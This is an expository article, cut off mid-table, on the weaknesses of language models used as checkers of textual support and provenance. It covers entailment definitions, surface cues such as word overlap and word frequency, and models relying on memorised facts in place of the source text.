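# Weaknesses of Language Models as Checkers of Textual Support and Provenance

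## What does it mean for a text to support a claim?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. People now use these models to check writing as well as to produce it. They ask whether a news report supports a sentence in a summary, whether a cited paper supports the statement that cites it, whether two parts of a contract conflict, or who made a remark. A language model used this way is a *checker*. Checkers make mistakes, and we can count those mistakes only after we establish the right answers.

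Readers can disagree about whether a text supports a claim, even when the claim repeats the text's words. Suppose a news report says, "The health agency said on Tuesday that the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65." Many readers would say this sentence supports the claim that the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65. A careful lawyer would say it supports only a claim about what the agency said. Each answer has a respectable theory behind it, and computational linguists were already arguing over the two theories in 2005.

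### Textual entailment and its three labels

The technical name for this relation is *textual entailment*. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave it a working definition for the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge (RTE), a competition for language-processing systems. The European research network PASCAL organised the challenge and documented it in its *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005). Each system received pairs of short texts, a text T (now usually called the "premise") and a hypothesis H, and had to decide whether T entails H. Under the working definition, T entails H if people who read T in the usual way can infer H from it. Entailment has a direction. "John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book", but not the other way round.

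The definition assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge, so a text about a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot makes cars. The PASCAL annotators had to mark a pair False if any part of the hypothesis did not follow from the text, but the inference did not have to be certain. One text described a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could, in theory, have survived until 1994, but they marked the pair True because the inference was very probable.

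Later rounds made the probability explicit. By 2011 the competition was run by NIST, the US standards institute, whose guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) define entailment by what a typical human reader of T would infer to be "most likely true". Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), found two faults in that wording. The first is that readers do not infer everything a text supports. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" supports the claim that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but most readers would never think of the phobia. A text supports what a reader would be *justified* in inferring from it, whether or not anyone does.

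The second fault is the definition's reference to likelihood. If a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but a reader who concluded outright that he lost would be going beyond the text, which doesn't say who won. Korman and colleagues therefore drop likelihood and define textual entailment as holding when a reader of the premise would be justified in concluding the hypothesis. Under this definition, a checker that accepts a claim because it is very likely true may be accepting one that the text doesn't support.

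The 2005 challenge allowed only two answers, True and False, and False covered both cases where T rules H out and cases where T leaves H open. The FraCaS test suite, a collection of 346 inference problems from the mid-1990s, had already separated these cases with the answers yes, no and unknown. According to MacCartney's *Natural Language Inference* (2009), the RTE organisers encouraged the same three-way split from 2008. The following round offered both the two-way and the three-way task (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). The three labels are now usually called *entailment*, *contradiction* (the source rules the claim out) and *neutral* (the source neither establishes the claim nor rules it out).

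### One passage, six claims

The vaccine sentence shows that a small change can give a claim a different label. The labels in this table follow a strict reading of the passage.

| Claim | Change from the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The health agency said that the vaccine might reduce hospital stays among people older than 65. | Wording only | Entailment |
| The health agency said on Tuesday that the vaccine reduces hospital stays in adults over 65. | No hedge | Neutral |
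| The vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65. | No speaker | Neutral |
| The health agency said on Tuesday that the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults of all ages. | Wider population | Neutral |
| The health agency has never commented on the vaccine. | Denial of the reported event | Contradiction |
| The vaccine's manufacturer said on Tuesday that the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65. | Different speaker | Neutral |

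Many distorted claims come out neutral rather than false because the passage gives no reason to believe them but doesn't rule them out. For example, the agency might have made a second, bolder statement on the same Tuesday, and the manufacturer might have put out an identical one.

The claim covers a wider population than the passage does. Replacing a narrow term with a broader one is often safe, as when "novel" becomes "book". Likewise, the passage entails that the agency saw a possible benefit for *some* adults. It does not entail the claim about "adults of all ages", which extends the agency's statement to people the agency did not mention.

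"The vaccine does not reduce hospital stays in adults over 65" is also, strictly, neutral rather than a contradiction of the passage. The passage establishes only that the agency made a statement, and agencies can be wrong. MacCartney reproduces a FraCaS problem with the same structure, in which Smith believed that a company had won a contract and the question is whether it did. The official answer is "unknown". A checker that takes reported speech as fact will therefore wrongly accept the vaccine claim without a speaker and wrongly call its denial a contradiction.

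### How strict should the relation be?

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to the RTE definition in the year it appeared. They wanted to separate what a text's words commit its author to from what a reader adds from world knowledge. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), recount the demands that followed, which were that the definition limit the use of world knowledge and that annotators distinguish entailment from *implicature*, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it.

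Korman and colleagues give a good example of an implicature. "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" suggests that some died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have written so. Yet the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived. Similarly, "may" in the vaccine passage suggests that the agency is not sure of the benefit, since an agency with firm proof would presumably have written "reduces". Other claims, such as "A government body commented on the vaccine", depend on world knowledge. Most readers would accept this claim because most health agencies are government bodies, but the passage does not establish that this one is.

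According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Christopher Manning argued in 2006 that the task should come naturally to untrained annotators, and that language technology should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. *Robust Textual Inference*, the announcement of an April 2006 talk, describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires (Manning, 2006). Zaenen and her co-authors had asked in their title whether local textual inference could be "defined or circumscribed". Manning replied in the title of an unpublished manuscript, listed under 2006 in his *Papers and publications*: "It's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it".

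Some evidence from the first RTE data favours Manning's view of what people mean by inference. Johan Bos and Katja Markert translated the test pairs into formal logic and looked for proofs. MacCartney reports that they found one for fewer than 4% of the problems, and that a quarter of those proofs were wrong. Much of that failure was due to the software, which lacked background facts and handled real English poorly. But many of the pairs that annotators had marked True were never logical consequences. The same data also show what worried Zaenen. One text described Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the annotators accepted this as entailing that Yemen's national language is Arabic. That is true, but the text doesn't mention language, and readers have to supply the fact from what they know about the region.

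The field never formally chose between the two positions, but it drifted towards Manning's. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point to the large collections of the 2010s, whose creators preferred natural judgements to rigorous guidelines. For one collection, paid online workers wrote hypotheses about photo captions and judged one another's work. Researchers also came to prefer the name *natural language inference*, and both sides of the dispute had thought "inference" the more accurate word. A drawback of the informal approach is that annotators still disagree about many pairs, no matter how many annotators are asked.

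The informal approach is also a problem for checking, because someone verifying a citation wants to know whether the cited document itself supports the claim, not whether a sensible person would believe it after drawing on everything else they know. That user needs *strict support*, a tighter relation in which the source alone establishes the claim, without outside knowledge or guesswork. The government-body claim meets the RTE standard for textual entailment but lacks strict support.

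The boundary of strict support is not sharp either, since every reader needs to know the language. Readers can surely use their knowledge that "might" is close to "may", but technical vocabulary is less clear. From the sentence "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", a chemist can conclude that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, but hardly anyone else can. Korman and colleagues use this example to explain why they make entailment relative to a group of readers. The definition of strict support leaves unclear whether the chemist is using knowledge of words or knowledge of the world, so people who build tests for checkers have to decide such cases one by one.

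The broadest sense of support covers everything a reader might reasonably gather from a text. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) studies these broader inferences, including those about people's intentions and emotional reactions, and treats entailment as the stricter notion. A reader of the vaccine passage might reasonably guess that the agency hopes older people will get vaccinated, but the passage does not entail this.

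### Support, truth and provenance

Support is a relation between a source and a claim, and it can hold even when both are false. Korman and colleagues illustrate the difference between inferring and believing with the sentence "The moon is made of green cheese." A reader can justifiably infer from it that the moon is made of cheese without believing either statement. Similarly, if a large trial later found that the vaccine has no effect on hospital stays, the passage would still support exactly the claims it supported before.

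A claim can also be true without the passage supporting it. Even if the vaccine does reduce hospital stays in adults of all ages, the passage would still not support the claim that it does. A checker that approves the claim because its training data contained the trial results has checked whether the claim is true, but the user asked whether the passage supports it.

*Provenance* is where a statement comes from: who said or wrote it, and in what document. The vaccine passage has two layers of provenance, because the agency made the statement and a news report carried it. The claim about the manufacturer reproduces the statement's content exactly but gets the speaker wrong. It is a provenance error if someone offers it as an account of where the quoted remark came from, but it is neutral as a free-standing claim about the manufacturer. The claim that drops the hedge has the right speaker and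 day but attributes content to the agency that the agency did not express.

*Grounded fact-checking* and citation checking both involve support and provenance. In the first, a system judges a claim against documents supplied to it. In the second, it judges a sentence with a reference against the document cited. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) introduced a framework for judging machine-generated text called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which is an influential attempt to define support for such uses. Its core test is whether an ordinary reader of the source would affirm the claim with "According to this source" in front of it. For example, if a news article reports that a health agency said a vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65, a claim that repeats this passes, but one that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" fails.

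The opening phrase asks the reader to judge whether one named document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. A person can agree about what a horoscope predicts without believing it. To make this judgment, the reader must know exactly what the claim is, so the formal definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* first covers standalone propositions and then extends to sentences that depend on context. For example, a reader can't judge whether a document supports "It may help that group" without knowing what "it" and "that group" refer to.

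The test does not resolve the dispute of 2005. "According to the health agency, the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65" clearly passes. "According to the news report, the vaccine may reduce hospital stays in adults over 65" is less clear. A relaxed reader would accept it, but a strict one would object that the report only relays the agency's view. AIS relies on an idealised "generic speaker" to settle such questions, and its creators acknowledge that anyone applying the definition with real annotators has to relax that ideal.

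### A model as a checker, and its two kinds of error

Using a model as a checker takes a source, a claim and an instruction, and yields a verdict. With the vaccine passage as the source and one row of the table as the claim, the instruction might read: "Using only the passage, decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither." Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, write the procedure as a function:

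FC(*c*, *S*) → (*l*, *E*)

Given a claim *c* and the set *S* of sentences in a source, the checker returns a label *l* and a set *E* of sentences from *S* as evidence. The labels are SUPPORT, REFUTE and NOT_ENOUGH_INFO, which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. Some evaluations merge REFUTE and NOT_ENOUGH_INFO into "not supported". This is enough for an editor who only wants to know which sentences to cut, but it doesn't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address.

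A checker can reach the right label for the wrong reason, so asking for evidence as well makes the test harder. One common measure gives credit only if the label is correct and the checker found at least one of the sentences human annotators picked out. Deng and colleagues go further with *evidence ablation*, in which they delete the sentences the checker cited and ask again. If only the vaccine sentence supported a claim, deleting it should change the verdict to NOT_ENOUGH_INFO, and a checker that still answers SUPPORT was relying on something else.

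A *false acceptance* occurs when a checker passes an unsupported claim as supported, such as approving "reduces" where the agency said "may reduce". A *false alarm* occurs when it flags a supported claim, or a consistent document, as faulty, such as rejecting the first claim in the table because it has "might" instead of "may". An editor who rechecks every flagged sentence will lose some time but catch the false alarms. False acceptances are likely to remain because hardly anyone rechecks the sentences that passed.

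A single accuracy figure can hide whether a program rejects supported claims or accepts unsupported ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims have support and ten do not. A program that always answers "supported" scores 90% and raises no false alarms, but it accepts every unsupported claim. The PASCAL organisers split their data equally between True and False, so a program that always gave the same answer would score only 50%. They also warned that results on data chosen this way do not directly predict performance in a particular application, where the mix will differ.

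Whether a verdict is an error depends on the standard of support. Suppose a checker approves the claim "A government body commented on the vaccine". That verdict is correct under the RTE rule but a false acceptance under the rule of strict support. Rejecting the claim would be a false alarm under the RTE rule and correct under strict support. If the annotators followed one rule and the model's instructions imply the other, some of the recorded errors are only disagreements about which rule applies.

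## Do word overlap and other surface patterns still sway the verdict?

The claim that the vaccine "reduces" hospital stays repeats nearly every word of the news report about the health agency, yet the report doesn't support it. A checker that relied on shared words would accept the claim. Shared wording is a *surface cue*, a feature of wording, style, format or labelling that correlates with the right verdict but does not determine it. Supported claims usually repeat their sources' wording, so a checker that relies on this cue will do well on ordinary material but badly on subtly distorted claims, which are the ones an editor most needs to catch.

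### Classifiers that never saw the source

Two groups of researchers trained programs to label entailment problems from the hypothesis alone. If the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, such a program should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten collections of problems and clearly beat that baseline on six. On the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), their program got 69% right, against 34% for the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a very simple text classifier and got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, a successor with more varied texts.

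The clues came from the paid online workers who wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. To work quickly, they fell into habits. One caption described a seller of bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker made the true sentence vaguer ("at least three people"), added a motive to the uncertain one (she was providing for her family) and put a "not" in the false one. Across the corpus, "nobody" and "sleeping" were associated with false sentences and "outdoors" with true ones. The workers' instructions had included a model answer about animals outdoors, which probably contributed to the pattern.

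Gururangan and colleagues then retested models that were given both texts, using only the problems their premise-blind classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 86.5% to 72.7%. It had evidently used the clues, though 72.7% is too high for a model that used nothing else.

These programs picked up the workers' habits because researchers had trained them on many thousands of the workers' sentences. A large language model can answer from a prompt without such training, and the crudest form of the failure seems to have disappeared. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), de Paiva, Gao and colleagues wrote 279 problems based on abstracts from a mathematics journal, then replaced every premise with the same irrelevant sentence, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemma 2 27B) correctly answered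 "neutral" 96% to 100% of the time.

Words that give away the correct label are still a danger for anyone who builds a test or trains a small checker, especially with machine-written examples. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier that saw only the resulting hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the training examples it wrote.

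### The HANS test of word overlap

A model can judge whether one text supports another merely by comparing their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs designed to expose this. In half of the pairs, relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer.

A program might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. It would then wrongly accept the premise "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge". The same rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The banker near the judge saw the actor" and the hypothesis is "The banker saw the actor". The rule works so often on ordinary text that a program's reliance on it would be hard to notice.

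HANS also tests for two narrower shortcuts. In the first, a model treats any unbroken run of words from the premise as entailed, so it wrongly infers "The lawyer danced" from "The senator near the lawyer danced". In the second, it treats any complete clause in the premise as entailed, so it wrongly infers "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model that was then the state of the art. All four did well on MultiNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where a shortcut fails, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap two nouns, such as "the judge" and "the lawyer".

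The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI where the overlap rule gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked (for example, "I don't care" as the premise and "I care" as the hypothesis), so a model could get them right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first. Small classifiers trained in the ordinary way still behave like this. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT averages 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads.

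### What survives in large models

Large models do better on HANS without special training, but they still make many errors. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, report accuracy of 76% for the open model Qwen3-235B, 74% for Gemma 3 27B and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. A program that always answered "entailment" would get 50%.

In a later revision of their paper, Sun and colleagues also tested how single cues affect GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. They drew 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with high word overlap between premise and hypothesis (above 0.8) and 3,000 with low overlap (below 0.2). Each label made up a third of each group. With high overlap, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" for 43% of pairs and "neutral" for 21%. With low overlap, it answered "entailment" for 32% and "neutral" for 37%.

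Sun and colleagues compare these figures with an even split into thirds. This is a loose standard, because a model that avoids "neutral" everywhere would depart from thirds even if the cue had no effect. The difference between the two groups is better evidence because both had the same mix of correct labels, but GPT-5.1 found entailment about a third more often where the wording matched.

Their main experiment combined cues that all favour entailment. Besides high word overlap, they used four others:

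- a hypothesis more than five words shorter than the premise
- a high score on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning
- a speculative word such as "might"
- a man in a mostly male occupation

They built one set of 6,000 problems that each had all five cues, and another in which each had three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without extended reasoning before the model answers.

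| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

The five-cue scores look very poor, but they depend on a debatable decision about the word "he". In a typical problem, the premise is about a plumber called Morgan who builds furniture, and the hypothesis is that "he might build furniture". The official label is entailment if the premise also calls Morgan "he", and neutral if it never indicates Morgan's sex, because Morgan could be a woman. The neutral label is correct under strict support, but many readers would take "he" as just a way of referring to Morgan. A checker that did the same would get every neutral problem wrong and could score at most 67%,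 since a third of the problems are neutral.

So part of the shortfall is a disagreement about the standard. That can't explain all of it, because the models also made more mistakes on contradictions than on entailments. The drop from three cues to five is hard to interpret because every five-cue problem includes the gender cue, but only some three-cue problems do. Alone, the gender cue affected GPT-5.1 much more than word overlap did. The model answered "neutral" for only 6% of pairs where gender was the only cue.

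The three-cue results therefore seem the better guide to surface cues in general. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps too little to justify its cost, but with three cues it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points. All four models now have stronger successors, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the weakness remains in them.

One likely cause is how models encode text. A language model turns a sentence into long lists of numbers, which it recalculates at each of its layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the encodings of an original sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a sentence with nearly the same words but another meaning. If the encodings captured only meaning, the paraphrase would always be closest to the original. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the sentence with matching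 words was often closer. This effect weakened in later layers but did not disappear. Models built specially to compare meanings did well when the main object changed, but poorly when only a relation changed, such as who did what to whom, as in the HANS swap. The study measured encodings, not verdicts, and a model may still reach the right verdict from an encoding that mixes wording with meaning.

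Word overlap also still helps models pass tests, so developers have little reason to notice when a model relies on it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of entailment problems about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a rule that looks only at the amount of shared wording. The rule picks the correct label out of three for 54% of the problems, and for 40% of a harder subset filtered to remove such clues.

### When one word is missing, and when none is

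The mathematical problems of de Paiva and colleagues include a natural example of high word overlap. The premise ends "we also prove that magnetic monopoles form an abelian group", and the hypothesis is the same sentence without "magnetic". The mathematicians labelled it neutral, because a proof about magnetic monopoles need not cover other kinds. None of the first five models the researchers tried (GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Claude 3 and Mistral Large) labelled it neutral.

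Leaving out an adjective is usually safe. If angry tourists helped the lawyer, for example, then tourists helped the lawyer. Here the omission widens a general claim, much as "adults of all ages" widened the agency's statement about adults over 65. A checker that treats every shortened sentence as supported will miss this error. Word matching may not fully explain this case, since physicists often say "monopole" when they mean the magnetic kind, and the models may have followed that usage.

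Word overlap alone does not determine the verdict, because a model can reject a claim identical to its source. De Paiva and colleagues asked models whether mathematical statements entail themselves. In a first round of 180 pairs, one model denied it once, for the sentence "We do not include any guiding examples". The model described the two sentences as identical and conveying the same information, but then concluded that there was "no logical inference or contradiction between them" and answered "neutral". It seems to have treated inference as requiring a new conclusion.

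A larger round produced 3 such false alarms in 2,312 pairs, or about one in 770, which an editor would hardly notice. In another check, the same researchers found a more serious inconsistency. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, but a model changed its verdict in about one case in ten when the two sentences were swapped. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024.

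### Rare words and common words

A subtler cue is word frequency, which doesn't require the premise and hypothesis to share any words. Specific words are rarer than general ones, so people write "sprint" less often than "run". Entailment often goes from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run", so in a true entailment the verb in the premise tends to be rarer than the verb in the hypothesis. A program could answer "entailment" whenever the premise has the rarer verb and often be right, without using the meaning of either verb.

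McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, illustrate this *relative frequency heuristic* with whiskey. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but not the reverse. The rule accepts a claim when its wording is more common than the source's, so it gets both directions right because "consists chiefly of" is the rarer phrase. But it also wrongly accepts the step from "The firm divested the factory" to "The firm built the factory", because "divested" is much rarer than "built". The firm may have bought the factory from someone else. The rule also wrongly rejects the step from "She bought the house" to "She purchased the house", because "purchased" is less common than "bought".

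To test whether models behave as if they followed this rule, McKenna and colleagues took pairs of short statements and replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one. For instance, they paired the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" with the premise "George Bush resided in Texas". A manual check showed that fewer than 10% of the new premises entailed their hypotheses, so nearly every verdict of "entailment" was a false acceptance. The researchers also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" to exclude *attestation bias*, the tendency to call a claim entailed because it is familiar from training data. They used Google's counts of words in books to estimate how common each phrase was.

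All three models tested made more false acceptances when the premise had the rarer phrase than when it had the more common one. The error was 1.6 times as likely for LLaMA-65B, 1.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM-540B. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained on text, not tuned to follow instructions, so the bias must have come from pretraining.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that training on entailment problems made models rely more on the frequency rule. They further trained four models on logically valid inferences and tested them on two groups of pairs, one where the rule gives the right answer and one where it gives the wrong answer. The scores below measure how well a model ranks entailed pairs above the rest, with 100 for a perfect ranking.

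| Model | Rule right, before training | Rule right, after training | Rule wrong, before training | Rule wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

Nearly all the improvement came in cases where the rule already gave the right answer. The smaller models had mostly become better at these typical cases, which a developer who looked only at the overall score would mistake for better inference. The 70-billion-parameter model hardly changed in either group, so the evidence that training strengthens the habit comes mainly from small models.

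Cheng and colleagues explain why training rewards the pattern. In WordNet, a large database of word meanings, general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs beneath them, such as "whisper". The entailment datasets they examined, including MultiNLI and the first RTE dataset, have the same slant. Neither word-frequency study covers a leading model from 2026.

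### Words such as "expert" and "study"

*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six more recent models on a related skill. Trained annotators read 50 English news articles and marked passages that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. One type, the authority-bias trigger, uses a credential in place of evidence. Quoting an expert is not enough to make a passage a trigger, so the annotators had to consider whether the article supported the expert's claim elsewhere. A checker similarly has to look past the wording.

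GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 then did the same task, with up to ten annotated articles as examples. With all ten, they found authority-bias triggers in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the annotators' final version. Of the passages the models marked for authority bias, 53% were in articles with no such trigger. In one article without triggers of any kind, all six models marked a sentence that named a public health agency only as the source of a factual claim, as in the vaccine report.

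Fettach and De Bie looked for words that might have misled the models. Among the passages that the models flagged as authority bias but the annotators did not, 59% contained a term such as "expert", "study" or "according to", or a title or institution, compared with 26% of random passages of the same length. The models similarly mistook negative words for manipulative negativity and references to the past for nostalgia.

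Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to the cue rather than to what makes a passage manipulative. The results are consistent with that, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Anyone looking for appeals to authority will tend to make mistakes in sentences that mention authorities, however they reason. A direct test would be to remove the word "expert" from a passage and ask the model again. The models were also given only a one-line definition of each trigger, while the annotators had the full codebook, and Fettach and De Bie did not request a reasoning mode. These conditions may account for some of the excess. The task is also hard for people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about which passages are triggers, the two annotators scored 0.50 with each other across all nine kinds of trigger, while the best model scored 0.22 against their final annotations.

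## Does the checker read the source or rely on what it already believes?

A checker can reach a verdict on a claim without using the source. Models learn many facts in training and store them in their numerical parameters, and a model can still draw on this *parametric knowledge* when reading a document. If an editor asks whether a news report supports the claim that a vaccine reduces hospital stays, the model might answer yes because its training data included a successful trial. The editor could not easily notice this, because the answer looks the same whether it comes from the report or from memory.

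Ordinary tests rarely reveal when a checker is relying on memory instead of reading the source. Most documents that people check are accurate and most widely repeated claims are true, so what the model remembers usually matches the source. To detect the problem, researchers have to construct cases where the two differ.

### Familiar claims with random premises

McKenna and colleagues replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one, as they had in their word-frequency study, but this time they kept the real names. A hypothesis such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas" therefore stayed as familiar as before, although it no longer followed from its premise.

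The researchers also had to find out which hypotheses were familiar. They couldn't search the training data, so they showed each model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They counted the hypothesis as *attested* if the model answered "true". They then compared how often the model wrongly answered "entailment" for attested hypotheses and for the rest.

GPT-3.5 made this false acceptance for 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so familiarity made the error 2.2 times as likely. The ratio was 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 1.9 for LLaMA-65B. The researchers had to exclude this attestation bias from their frequency experiment. Like the word-frequency bias, it must come from pretraining.

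A few of the random premises happened to entail their hypotheses, but these could explain much of the gap only if nearly all of them involved familiar hypotheses, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore whether they were true, but this barely helped. False acceptances fell slightly for both groups, to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and 17.6% for the others, so the model was still 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept an attested hypothesis.

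How much accuracy suffers depends on whether familiarity favours the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that recognises the second sentence will get this right without reading the first. The reverse inference fails, because a company can own another without having bought it, but "Google bought YouTube" is still familiar, so familiarity favours the wrong answer. McKenna and colleagues scored the models separately on pairs where familiarity gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 fell from 85.0 on the first set to 10.8 on the second, LLaMA from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5.

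The size of the drop varied with the material. On pairs from the first RTE challenge, PaLM fell only from 87.1 to 83.4. A lighter test of GPT-4 used a different score, F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are correct with the share of true entailments that are accepted. GPT-4 beat a program that accepts every pair by 14.8 points where familiarity helped and by 5.6 points where it misled.

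### Names as keys to memory

McKenna and colleagues suspected that names prompt a model to recall what it learned in training, so they tested models by changing the names in a sentence pair while keeping the logic the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". A model that relied only on the wording would treat both pairs alike.

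The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model accepted.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders ("location X") | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5 missed 8% of the entailments with the original names and 45% when those names were replaced with random common ones. Much of its original success had therefore depended on recognising the facts. The researchers describe names as "indices" to memory, meaning that the model uses them to retrieve what it has read. This would also explain why common names did more harm than rare ones. For example, a model has read a lot about Helsinki but nothing about apple exports from there, which could count against a claim that Helsinki exports apples. It has little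 stored under a rare name that could count against the same claim.

Some of the drop may have occurred because the new sentences are odd, since a model could reasonably be less certain about "exports Granny Smith". But placeholders, which are not odd in this way, also lowered recall sharply for GPT-3.5 and PaLM, though hardly at all for LLaMA.

Reliance on memory can lead a checker to reject supported claims as well as accept unsupported ones. News and research consist largely of claims that match nothing in the checker's training data, so a checker with this habit might reject a correct summary of a surprising new report about a famous company.

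### Taking away the evidence

McKenna and colleagues changed the premises in advance. Deng and colleagues' method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, instead runs for four rounds, each time deleting the sentences the checker cited for its latest verdict and asking it again.

Deng and colleagues show a typical failure by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Given the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the model answered SUPPORT and correctly cited the first sentence of the source. Without that sentence, it still answered SUPPORT but cited the seventh sentence, which did not establish the claim.

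The main test used FEVER, a large collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The researchers kept only claims that the source supports or refutes. Let *a*₀ be the checker's accuracy with the full source and *a*₁ the percentage of claims that still receive the original correct label after the first deletion. The main measure is then

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀

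A high value is good because the checker should drop the original label when the evidence for it is removed. The score ranges from 0%, if the checker keeps all its correct verdicts, to 100%, if it drops them all.

GPT-4o-mini started with an accuracy of 87.24%. Its sensitivity was 54.91%, meaning that it kept 45.09% of its correct verdicts after losing the sentences it had cited for them. This amounts to about 39 of every 100 claims. A similar measure, which compares the fourth round with the start, implies that the model still gave the original correct label for 19 of every 100 claims at the end.

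The table gives these figures for all four unmodified models and for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained further. The last two columns are calculated from the scores they published.

| Checker | Accuracy with full source (%) | Immediate Sensitivity (%) | Original label after one deletion (%) | Original label after four deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 54.91 | 39 | 19 |
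| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 75.15 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.19 | 66.95 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.08 | 43.79 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 86 | 86 |
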